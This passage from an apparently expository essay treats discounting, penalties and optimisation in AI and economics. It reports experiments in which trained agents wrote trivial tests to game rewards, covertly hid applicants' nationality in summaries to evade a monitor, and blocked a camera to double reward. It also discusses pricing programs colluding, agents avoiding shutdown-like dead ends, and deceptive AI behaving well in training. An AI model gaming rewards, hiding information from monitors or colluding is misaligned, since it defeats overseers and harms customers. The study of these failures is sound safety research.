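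Massiani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the exponential growth when one bad state leads inevitably to another, which is to penalise the first state instead of the second. In the car example, the driver is penalised for getting too close to stop in time, instead of for the collision. H in the formula for K is then 1, because the penalty starts one step after the unsafe action. With rewards between 0 and 1, K only has to exceed 1/β − 1, which is 0.01 for a β of 0.99 and 0.11 for a β of 0.9, however long the collision takes to follow. A regulator can apply the same approach by charging a factory when it dumps its waste, instead of when people fall ill, but it must be able to tell at the time that the dumping will do harm.

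### Where the guarantees stop

Both results assume that somebody has listed the states that count as failures. An engineer can do this for a robot that falls over, but it is much harder for the insurer's software. The optimiser in Beale and colleagues' problem starts with no information about which pricing rules stakeholders will punish, and a larger penalty doesn't help if the agent can't tell what triggers it.

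The time to failure must also have an upper limit. If a pollutant might take 50 or 500 years to make people ill, the penalty has to be large enough for the longer delay. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the penalty must be multiplied by about 70 billion. If the delay has no upper limit, no finite penalty is guaranteed to work for an agent that discounts at a constant rate.

Both proofs also assume that each action has one certain result. A large enough penalty can still deter an agent who might escape it, as long as the safe alternative carries no risk. Suppose the factory owner saves £20 by causing damage and has a one-in-three chance of being fined for it 20 years later. Without discounting, a fine of just over £60 would deter him. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the fine would have to be about £163, or 2.7 times as much. Uncertainty becomes a problem when every available action might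 lead to harm.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch but don't test an extension to chance outcomes. In this extension, an action is acceptable if the best later choices keep the overall risk of a violation below some level p. An unacceptable action must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, and by their definitions q can't exceed p. Raising the penalty may therefore reduce the value of an acceptable action at least as fast as that of an unacceptable one. Their formula for the necessary penalty then has a negative denominator, so it doesn't give a penalty that works.

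Most learning programs estimate values with a neural network, which can't treat each state separately, so a penalty in one place may alter the estimates elsewhere. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. The model an agent uses to look ahead may also be wrong. Thomas and colleagues prove a version of their result for an agent that considers a set of possible next states and assumes the worst. This result holds if the set always includes the true next state and some action looks good enough even on that assumption. In unfamiliar situations, the set may have to be so broad that no action looks good enough. Their own program averaged over its models instead, because assuming the worst seemed to make it too cautious to explore.

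### When a small risk is acceptable

Penalties have another weakness when the designer wants to allow a limited amount of risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that has two actions. The cautious one earns nothing and never fails, while the risky one earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer will accept a discounted risk of up to 0.01. A failure one step away counts for 0.1, so the agent earns the most within the limit by taking the risky action with a probability of 10%.

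No penalty reliably produces this behaviour. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ and the penalty is P, its expected return is:

0.1θ(1 − 0.1P)

When P is below 10, the expression in brackets is positive, and the agent does best by always taking the risky action. When P is above 10, it does best by never taking it. At exactly 10, the expression is zero and every value of θ gives the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose the right policy over failing every time.

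A theorem called strong duality guarantees that, for such problems, there is a penalty under which at least one best policy respects the limit. In this example, however, most of the best policies under that penalty either break the limit or earn less than they could. A limit of zero avoids the problem, because the agent can then follow a fixed rule and never enter a doomed state. But many real decisions involve an accepted risk. A city that wants to keep its roads open can't require the chance of a fatal accident to be zero, and a large enough penalty for accidents would make its optimiser close the roads. The city would have to state the acceptable level of risk as a separate constraint.

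### A sole owner who destroys the stock

In the cases so far, the agent was penalised for a harmful choice. An owner may also ruin something whose loss he bears himself. Economists often explain overfishing by open access, where no fisher has a reason to leave fish for others to catch. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, studied extinction as a result of maximising profit, and his analysis applies even to a sole owner.

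For its owner, an animal left alive is an investment whose return is the growth it adds to the population. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) summarises the standard result that extinction is usually more profitable than continued harvesting when the discount rate exceeds the species' maximum growth rate. In that case, the owner usually earns more by catching every animal and investing the money.

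Suppose one company owns a population of 50,000 whales and makes £1,000 from each whale it catches, however many are left. A very small population grows at 4% a year, and the growth rate falls steadily to zero as the population approaches 100,000, the most the ocean can support. At 50,000, the population adds 1,000 whales a year, the most it ever can, so the company could catch that many each year and earn £1 million a year forever. If it caught all the whales now, it would have £50 million, which would earn £2.5 million a year at 5% interest.

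The company can catch some of the whales and leave the rest. It gains by catching one more whale as long as the interest on £1,000 is greater than the value of the yearly growth that whale would have added. The table shows the point at which catching another whale no longer pays.

| Discount rate | Whales left | Catch in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37,500 | 938 |
| 2% | 25,000 | 750 |
| 3% | 12,500 | 438 |
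| 4% or more | 0 | 0 |

The company in this example knows exactly how many future whales it is giving up, and its score counts all of its own losses. Whether the species survives depends only on the discount rate, so here a low enough rate would save it. A fine for extinction would work less well. At a 5% discount rate, the company loses money on every whale it leaves alive, so it would keep only the smallest population the law accepted.

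Sources differ on Clark's exact threshold. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes another article by Clark, from 1973, in which a population goes extinct if the discount rate is more than twice its maximum reproductive potential. The difference probably comes from the cost of hunting. Whales are cheaper to find when they are plentiful, which gives the owner a second reason to keep a large population.

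Let f(x) be the yearly growth of a population of size x, and m(x) the profit on each animal caught at that size. Catching exactly the growth earns m(x)f(x) a year. The owner stops reducing the population where the yearly profit that one more animal adds, as a share of m(x), equals the discount rate:

f′(x) + m′(x)f(x)/m(x) = ρ

The primes stand for the change caused by one more animal. The first term can't exceed the maximum growth rate, g. If the last animal is still worth catching, and each additional animal raises m(x) by less than the one before, the second term can't exceed f(x)/x, which is also at most g. A discount rate above 2g therefore guarantees extinction under these assumptions. If the profit per animal is constant, as in the example, the second term is zero and a rate of g is enough.

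A company that cares only about profit will also leave the last few hundred whales alone, at any discount rate, if finding them costs more than they would sell for. But a population that small could still die out by chance. Struben also objects that people cite Clark's conclusion as fact, when real owners misjudge populations, respond late and don't act purely rationally.

Clark's result for high discount rates assumes that total profit rises in proportion to the catch. This is unrealistic for a company that would flood the market by selling 50,000 whales at once. Cropper examines an owner who makes less profit on each additional animal as the yearly catch grows. A discount rate above the maximum growth rate then leads to extinction only if the population starts out small. If it starts out large enough, the owner may do better to let it settle at a sustainable size.

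Cropper also proves that a low discount rate doesn't always protect a species. Some populations have a minimum viable size, below which deaths outnumber births. Just above that size, numbers recover very slowly. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 whales, 1,010 are left, and the surplus over the minimum grows by at most 4% a year. The surplus would take at least 115 years to grow from 10 to 1,000. At a discount rate of 3%, which is below the growth rate, a pound of profit in 115 years is worth about 3p today. The owner will prefer to catch the remaining whales now if they are still profitable to catch. Cropper notes that earlier open-access hunting may have left the population so small.

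## When caring less about the future prevents harm

In most of the cases so far, the unethical option brought its benefits first and did its harm later, so heavier discounting made it look better. But some wrongdoing takes patience. A fraudster may spend years winning a victim's trust before stealing anything, and one who cared only about this month's income wouldn't bother.

### Three schedules of gain and loss

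Consider three invented options, with all sums in thousands of pounds. In each case the alternative is to do nothing, which scores zero.

- A builder can save 10 now by leaving out fireproofing, but will pay 15 in compensation in ten years. At a discount rate of ρ, this scores 10 − 15e^(−10ρ).
- A financial adviser can spend 10 now on free advice to win a client's trust, then embezzle 15 in ten years without getting caught. This scores −10 + 15e^(−10ρ).
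- A company can spend 10 now on a plant with a forged safety certificate, sell it for 30 in year 5, and pay 25 to injured workers in year 20. This scores −10 + 30e^(−5ρ) − 25e^(−20ρ).

| Discount rate, ρ | Builder | Adviser | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5.0 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| 2% | −2.3 | +2.3 | +0.4 |
| 5% | +0.9 | −0.9 | +4.2 |
| 10% | +4.5 | −4.5 | +4.8 |
| 25% | +8.8 | −8.8 | −1.6 |

The builder leaves out the fireproofing only at discount rates above about 4.1%, where the weight on the compensation drops below two-thirds. The adviser's sums are the same with the signs reversed, so he embezzles only at rates below 4.1%. The company forges the certificate only at rates between about 1.8% and 21%. Below that range, the compensation is weighted too heavily for forgery to be worthwhile, and above it, the sale is discounted too heavily to justify the cost of the plant.

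If an agent's discount rate rises from 3% to 6%, the builder's option becomes attractive, the adviser's stops being attractive, and the company's stays attractive. More discounting therefore does not always lead to more wrongdoing. If all of an option's gains come before all of its losses, raising the rate can only move the agent towards it, and if all the losses come first, only away from it. When gains and losses alternate, as they do for the company, the choice can switch more than once as the rate rises.

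The reversal also occurs in a large search. In this example, the search covers the usual 10,000 options with normally distributed returns, and 10% of them are Red. Each Red option costs half a standard deviation more than a Green one at the start, earns a full standard deviation more after ten years, and never brings a penalty. With no discounting, Red options have a mean advantage of 0.5 standard deviations, and a Red option is chosen in 41% of searches. That share falls to about 14% at a discount rate of 5%, about 6% at 10%, and between 2% and 3% at 20%.

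### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

If the first step of a harmful plan is rewarded only later, an agent trained to maximise only the immediate reward for each step has no incentive to take it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used this idea at Google DeepMind to develop a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. A reward hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough on its own. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected.

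MONA sets the discount factor β to zero, so later rewards have no effect on the choice of action. On its own, this would make the agent useless for most long tasks, so an overseer also scores each action for how much it seems to improve the prospects of the whole task. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of:

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only through steps that look promising to the overseer. It gets no credit for a step just because the step later raised its reward.

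Suppose an agent first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. With made-up scores, thorough tests earn 0.9 for quality and easy ones earn 0.8, but the program later earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. In ordinary training with no discounting, the total is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, only the quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8 count at the first step, so the agent learns to write thorough tests.

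Farquhar and colleagues also prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the state its action produces and the two scores it receives there. One of those scores is the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good.

### What the MONA experiments found

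The first experiment resembled the tests example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a program that always gave that answer would pass. This agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

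On his podcast, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, why the MONA agent didn't also write easy tests, which were just as correct. Lindner replied that the model rating the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. His team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Some of MONA's success here may therefore come from this bias in the ratings. But ordinary training used the same rater and still produced easy tests, so the bias alone wasn't enough to prevent them.

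In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 for each right decision and lost 1 for each wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

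The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its choice of words. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

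The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a grid where an agent could push boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera first could push in a second box and earn twice the reward. Here the overseer's approval came from a program that already had the intended solution.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera more often. When the approval was accurate, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the job as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job. There was still a range of horizons long enough to do the job but too short to block the camera, and making the camera harder to block widened this range. But in practice, a developer wouldn't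 know how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for this experiment from the original team's released data and adds a small test with a less reliable overseer.

| Result | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal overseer | MONA, learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

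The first two columns aren't an independent replication, because Heath took them from the released results. The 91.5% may also overstate how reliably ordinary training produces the trick. The published graph shows the best of three runs by measured reward, and one of the three ordinary runs never learned to block the camera.

In Heath's own test, two simple statistical models learned to predict whether an action belonged to intended or cheating behaviour, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. The best resulting agent never cheated but usually failed at the task, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run also lasted only about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The test shows that a learned overseer can be too weak to teach the task,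 but not that such an overseer would remain safe after full training.

### The cost of restricting the horizon

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise total reward. This can mean better work when the measure is wrong, as in the programming experiment, but it is a real loss when the measure is right. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see why the move was good would not have approved it.

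Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging than it looks. He notes that Lee took the move seriously when he returned to the board, and that commentators partly understood it once they saw it. Other computer moves make sense only to people who look ten moves ahead. Filan suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expects such agents to become much better than people at some tasks, because people can often recognise a good idea they could not have had themselves. He finds research proposals, for example, much easier to judge than to write.

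A small theorem supports this. Suppose the overseer's approval of each possible action exactly equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it. An agent that picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval will then do at least as well as the expert from every state. But this guarantee is only relative to the expert, and a real overseer's estimates will contain mistakes.

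A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, either. In an example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91, because the path that is best over two steps leads to a large loss at the third. Like the forged certificate, this path attracts an agent with moderate foresight. An agent may also take the first step of a cheating strategy by accident if that step happens to score well. MONA removes the incentive to search for such steps but can't guarantee that the agent never takes one.

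The overseer also has to base approval on judgement about the future, because using the actual results can restore the original incentive. When Farquhar and colleagues approved each loan summary based on the decision a second, unchanging model made from it, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. It could now cooperate with the second model instead of its own later self. A prediction market might have the same fault. If traders noticed the hidden nationality and correctly predicted a high reward, the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

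### Patience and price-fixing

Patience can also help separate agents cooperate, with good or bad results. Suppose two shops sell the same product. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 per period. A shop that undercuts the other earns 18 once, but after that neither trusts the other, so both charge a low price and each earns 5 per period.

With a discount factor of β, keeping the price high forever is worth 10/(1 − β), while undercutting is worth 18 + 5β/(1 − β). Keeping the price high is at least as good when:

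β ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 5), or about 0.62

If the shops set prices once a year, they can sustain the high price at any discount rate up to about 49% a year. If they set prices every week, they can sustain it at any rate up to about 2,500% a year, because the gain from undercutting lasts only a week before the other shop responds. Software that changes prices quickly can therefore make collusion easier even if its owner is impatient, provided that its discount factor reflects the short time between changes.

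The same calculation applies to honest trade. Suppose two merchants in different countries send each other goods on trust. Each earns 10 per period if both keep their word, 18 once by keeping the other's goods and sending nothing, and 5 per period after trust breaks down. The merchants also need a β of at least 0.62 to keep trading honestly. In both cases, the prospect of losing future cooperation deters cheating. The cases differ ethically because the shops' customers pay the high price and have no say in the arrangement. Impatient agents would break up the price-fixing, but would also cheat their trading partners.

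(This threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it certain. Two patient shops that expect each other to charge a low price will go on doing so, because neither gains by raising its price alone.)

Learning programs can reach such arrangements without being told to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which programs set prices by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. The main version had two sellers, each choosing from 15 prices. Each program saw the previous period's prices but could not send messages. With a β of 0.95, the programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition.

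The experimenters then forced one program to cut its price, to see whether the high prices depended on a threat. The other program cut its price too, and both went back to high prices over the next few periods. The punishment was milder than the permanent breakdown in the shop example, but it also made a price cut unprofitable.

Programs colluded less when they gave less weight to future profit. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor, β, from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs' share of the extra profit a cartel would earn fell from over 80% to about 16%. It then rose slightly as β fell further, which the theory of repeated games doesn't predict. They attribute the rise to the learning method, in which β also affects how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. The discount factor is therefore an imperfect measure of how much weight these programs give to future profit, although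 the overall trend fits the theory.

Pricing programs can, however, reach high prices without valuing future profits. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) studied programs that gave no weight to future profits. When each program learned only about the price it had actually charged, prices could settle close to the monopoly level. When each program also worked out what it would have earned at other prices, prices became competitive. Programs of the first kind can get stuck at high prices because they estimate poorly what a lower price would earn. A regulator who required pricing software to be short-sighted would remove the threat of future punishment as a reason to keep prices high, but customers might still pay the same high prices.

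Language models complicate this further because they have no pricing discount factor for an owner to set. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on these models charged more than the competitive price when told to maximise long-run profit. It also found that small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how much more they charged.

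### Keeping options open

A patient agent also has more to gain from keeping its options open. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), defines the power of a state roughly as the reward an agent could obtain from there by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states that leave more options open. Some of its strongest results concern the limit in which the agent hardly discounts future rewards at all.

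A simple invented case shows how the discount factor affects an agent's choice. The agent must choose between a dead end, where it stays forever, and a junction. From the junction, it moves one step later to one of n final states and stays there. The dead end might represent being switched off. Each state's reward is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the rewards before it chooses.

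If the agent goes to the junction, it gets the junction's reward for one step and the best of the n final rewards at every step after that. The junction's reward averages ½, and the best of n random numbers averages n/(n + 1). The share of possible reward functions for which the junction is the better choice is:

(1 − β) × ½ + β × n/(n + 1)

| Discount factor, β | 3 final states | 9 final states | 99 final states |
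|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 86% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

An agent with a β of zero cares only about the reward of the next state, so the options beyond the junction don't affect its choice. A patient agent avoids the dead end under most reward functions, even though none of them includes a term for survival or control. It does so under fewer reward functions when the options are further away. With nine final states and a β of 0.9, the share falls from 86% to about 64% if the options open up after ten steps instead of one.

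These percentages are shares of reward functions, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. If a developer rewards an agent for switching off when asked, it makes no difference that most other reward functions would have favoured staying on. The theorems describe optimal agents, whereas a trained agent does whatever its training reinforced. The percentages also depend on which outcomes we treat as separate. If the nine final states differed only in some irrelevant detail, and so always had the same reward, the junction would be the better choice for exactly half of the reward functions at any β.

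A defender of the theorems can reply that designers often don't consider shutdown when they write a reward, so the reward has no particular connection to it, and the count is a reasonable warning of what to expect from a capable and patient agent. This seems fair, but it supports only a presumption about one kind of mistake, not a probability that a real system will seek power. Short-sightedness also doesn't make an agent willing to be switched off. With β at zero, the agent in the example still avoids the dead end whenever the junction's immediate reward is higher, which is half the time.

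### Can developers rely on short-sightedness?

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a button to explain the appeal of short-sighted agents. Pressing it gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode (one run of its task) and −10 in the next. An agent that refrains gives up reward now to avoid a larger loss later. A deceptive AI would make a similar trade if it put off its own aims and behaved well in training so that it could pursue them after release. An agent that always pressed the button would have no motive to make that trade.

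Developers control how they train an agent, but training doesn't fully determine how the agent thinks. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only short-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself cares only about the short term. Myopic training may not produce myopic cognition.

Developers could select for agents that sacrifice immediate reward for later gains, even if they train the agents only on immediate reward. Suppose a company trains a hundred sales agents on each day's sales alone, but every three months it replaces the worst half with copies of the agents that sold most over the whole quarter. An agent that happens to give up a sale today to win a loyal customer will tend to survive this selection.

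Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might refrain from pressing the button. It may reason that earlier versions of itself thought the same way, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too. It then gives up 1 but expects to have avoided a loss of 10. Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If the button instead takes 10 from every agent after the thousandth time step, an agent that sees more than a 10% chance that it has already passed that step will refrain, because its expected loss from pressing is greater than 1.

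Someone who favours myopic training can answer that these agents lose 1 unit of reward each time they refuse to press. If training adjusts an agent after each episode using only that episode's reward, it pushes the agent towards pressing, whatever its reasons for refusing. This answer is convincing while training continues, but it doesn't cover selection across episodes. It also gives less assurance about an agent that reasons in a new way after release, when the adjustments have stopped.

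As Filan recounts it, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in 2020. He argued that if an overseer approves actions by imagining their consequences, training will favour an agent that plans for consequences the overseer will like when imagining them. For example, an agent writing a book might start with a paragraph that leads towards propaganda for AI. The overseer imagines a book that sells well, fails to notice the propaganda, and approves the paragraph. The agent has then learned to pursue a long-term plan, even though it was trained only to get approval for its next action.

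Lindner accepted that such a strategy could be optimal under MONA, but thought an agent was unlikely to learn it in training. An agent that doesn't already plan this way would have to try the early steps by chance, and the overseer would usually find them odd and approve of them less than honest steps.

Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic example. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer predicts that he will feel good and approve of the result later, so he approves now. Training then pushes the AI towards stronger intoxicants one small step at a time. Lindner conceded that MONA would fail in this case, because the overseer based his present approval on the approval he expected to give later.

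Lindner and Filan agreed that the danger arises when an overseer foresees the high reward but not the trick that produces it. An overseer who foresees neither won't approve the first step, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thinks people rarely foresee only the reward when they work through a plan in their heads. Filan worries about plans that create another optimiser, such as a company or a computer program, because people may correctly expect it to achieve its target without knowing how.

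Another, simpler argument against short-sightedness is that a myopic agent gives delayed harm no weight. It would leave out the fireproofing, because that saves money now and any fire would happen later. MONA avoids this only if the overseer knows at the time that harm will follow, as the regulator does when charging a factory for dumping its waste.

A supporter of MONA can point out that a patient agent may not know about the harm either. Ordinary training teaches an agent about a harm only if the harm lowers its reward before training ends, and a fire ten years from now will not. The patient agent has no advantage with such harms unless it can work out the danger itself and its objective counts the people who would be hurt. But when a harm does lower the reward during training, the patient agent can learn to avoid it even if the overseer did not foresee it, while the myopic agent cannot.

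MONA doesn't address harm done within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could cheat by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer, which took no planning. A small penalty for long programs limited this. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are usually easier to spot than ones spread over many steps, and they advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. For very capable agents, the steps may have to be very small, because a single email or bank transfer can do serious damage.

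## Other objectives and other ways of searching

An owner who knows that the score omits some penalties can change what the software maximises or how it searches. Several such changes make the software less likely to choose unethical options, but most require the owner to know something about which options are unethical.

### Subtracting an estimated penalty

Subtracting an estimate of the penalties from the score can reduce the advantage of discriminatory rules without eliminating it. In the earlier insurance figures, penalties on discriminatory rules averaged £2.50, with a standard deviation of £3.30, and software that ignored them picked a discriminatory rule in 87% of searches. If the software instead subtracts £2.50 from the score of every discriminatory rule, the deduction is right on average, so the mean advantage, Δ, falls to zero. But the penalties still vary, which leaves the spread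 advantage, γ, at 0.2, and the software still picks a discriminatory rule in 54% of searches.

The search favours rules whose penalties the software most underestimates. If scores are normally distributed, the best-scoring of 1,000 discriminatory rules has an average penalty of about £8.40, more than three times the deduction.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who trusts it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options the expected disappointment is about 2.0, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9.

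The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 according to their 2007 correction, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and the decision-maker finds the best option 73% of the time. When the gaps are three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the decision-maker finds the best option 98% of the time.

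More accurate estimates make discriminatory rules much less likely to win. If the software estimated each penalty separately, with errors half as large (a standard deviation of £1.65), a discriminatory rule would win only about 18% of searches. But later penalties are usually harder to estimate, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, so the software may favour options whose harm comes late even if its owner doesn't discount.

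Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar options, and moves noisier estimates further. After the flat deduction of £2.50, the scores of discriminatory rules have a variance of about 36, of which 25 reflects real differences in what the rules earn. The software should keep 25/36, or about 70%, of the amount by which a discriminatory rule beats the average, so a rule that scored £20 above average would count as £14 above. Discriminatory rules then win less than 1% of searches, well below their 10% share, because the fair rules have more reliable scores. The correction requires knowing which rules are discriminatory and how much their penalties vary. Shrinking every score by the same proportion towards the same average wouldn't change the ranking.

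### Removing options judged unethical

The owner can instead remove suspect options before the software chooses. Suppose a filter catches 90% of Red options, regardless of their scores, and removes no Green ones. With the usual 10,000 options, 1,000 of them Red, about 100 Red options remain. If returns are normal and Δ is 0.5, the chance of a Red winner falls from 41% to about 6%. If γ is also 0.2, the chance falls from 87% to about 28%, still far above the Red share of the remaining options, which is about 1%.

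In practice, a filter misses some kinds of unethical option more than others. A filter that blocks rules that use customers' names will pass a rule that infers ethnicity from postcodes, and if such rules are just as profitable as the ones it blocks, the filter makes little difference. The discount rate affects a filter only if whoever judges the options discounts the harm.

Beale and colleagues, who favour rejecting unethical outcomes during the search itself, cite *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, in which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) set out a framework for what they call Seldonian algorithms. The user defines one or more measures of undesirable behaviour, and the designer has to supply an algorithm that keeps each one within its limit with high probability. The preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), writes the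 requirement as:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g is above zero when that solution behaves unacceptably. The user also chooses δ, the acceptable chance of error, which is unrelated to time preference here. If δ is 5%, the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution at most 5% of the time. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, the algorithm returns a solution only when there is enough evidence that it meets the constraints.

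Suppose an insurer decides that quotes for otherwise identical customers with different names may differ by at most £5 on average. The software finds a profitable rule, then tests it on new pairs of invented customers. The average gap in the test is £2, and no single gap can be more than £50 in either direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true average gap is £5.87 after 1,000 pairs, or £3.22 after 10,000. The software can therefore adopt the rule only after the larger test.

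Here the software tests only the winning rule, on data it hasn't used before. If it tested all 10,000 rules on the same pairs, up to 5% of the unacceptable rules could pass by luck, and it would then pick the most profitable rule that passed. This is the optimiser's curse again. The software can avoid it by dividing the 5% chance of error among the 10,000 tests. The limit after 10,000 pairs then rises from £3.22 to £4.47, so the rule still passes.

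The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad solution, not the share of its returned solutions that are bad. If every available rule were discriminatory, the algorithm would return nothing at least 95% of the time, but every rule it did return would be discriminatory. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues also don't claim to prevent behaviour the user never thought of. A test also can't detect a harm that leaves no trace in present data. Such data can show a gap in quotes, but may not show an illness that a chemical will cause in 20 years. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify only its own solutions, so it can't regulate a system somebody else has already trained.

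### Absolute prohibitions

An owner could also forbid some acts, whatever the gain. Barrington (2023) defends this in *Absolutist AI* as a safeguard against faulty values. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that we would want an AI to kill millions of people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI has faulty values that would make it want to. If the AI does want to kill millions of people, faulty values are about a million times likelier to be the reason. A ban would therefore almost always improve the AI's behaviour. It would also work at any discount rate, because the AI wouldn't weigh the harm against the benefits.

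The best-known objection is that almost any act might kill somebody, so an agent that refused every such risk couldn't drive to the supermarket. An agent that refused only certain killings could take enormous risks. It also doesn't help to have the agent minimise the expected violation of its duties and use benefits only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so the agent would nearly always take the least risky option, however small the difference in risk.

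Barrington replies by rounding the expected violation before comparing options. Suppose the agent rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.02. If a drive has a one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone, its expected deaths round to zero, so convenience can justify it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is one expected death, which doesn't round to zero. An agent that ignored small probabilities might dismiss both risks, which is one reason Barrington rounds expectations instead.

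Risks that each round to zero can still add up. A thousand decisions that each carry 0.004 expected deaths carry four in total. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk.

A more theoretical objection is that such an agent violates the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if you ought to do something whether or not a certain fact is true, you ought to do it even when you don't know whether it is true. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is chamber 1, firing will kill Amber, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If it is any other chamber, firing will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger.

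If Ronnie knew whether chamber 1 was loaded, he should not fire either way, because he would either certainly kill Amber or frighten her for nothing. But if he doesn't know, the risk of killing her is 1%, which coarse enough rounding reduces to zero. The small chance of saving many lives then outweighs the fright, so he should fire.

Barrington accepts that the agent violates the principle, but argues that this doesn't make it behave irrationally and that its environment won't pressure it to abandon its duties. Even so, the example suggests a practical problem with delayed harms. Ronnie has a reason not to look inside the revolver, because anything he learned would stop him from firing. Similarly, software with a rounded prohibition might do better by its own standards if it never investigated whether a profitable chemical kills people. The owner would have to require the investigation separately.

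The owner must also describe the forbidden act well. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves.

### Pushing an imperfect score too hard

All these repairs leave some error in the score, and a more powerful search can make even a small error matter. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Recent mathematical work treats the score as the true goal plus an error. For the insurer, the goal is the true return, T. Rearranging the earlier equation gives A = T + (C − Q), so the error consists of the missing penalty, C, and the other forecasting mistakes.

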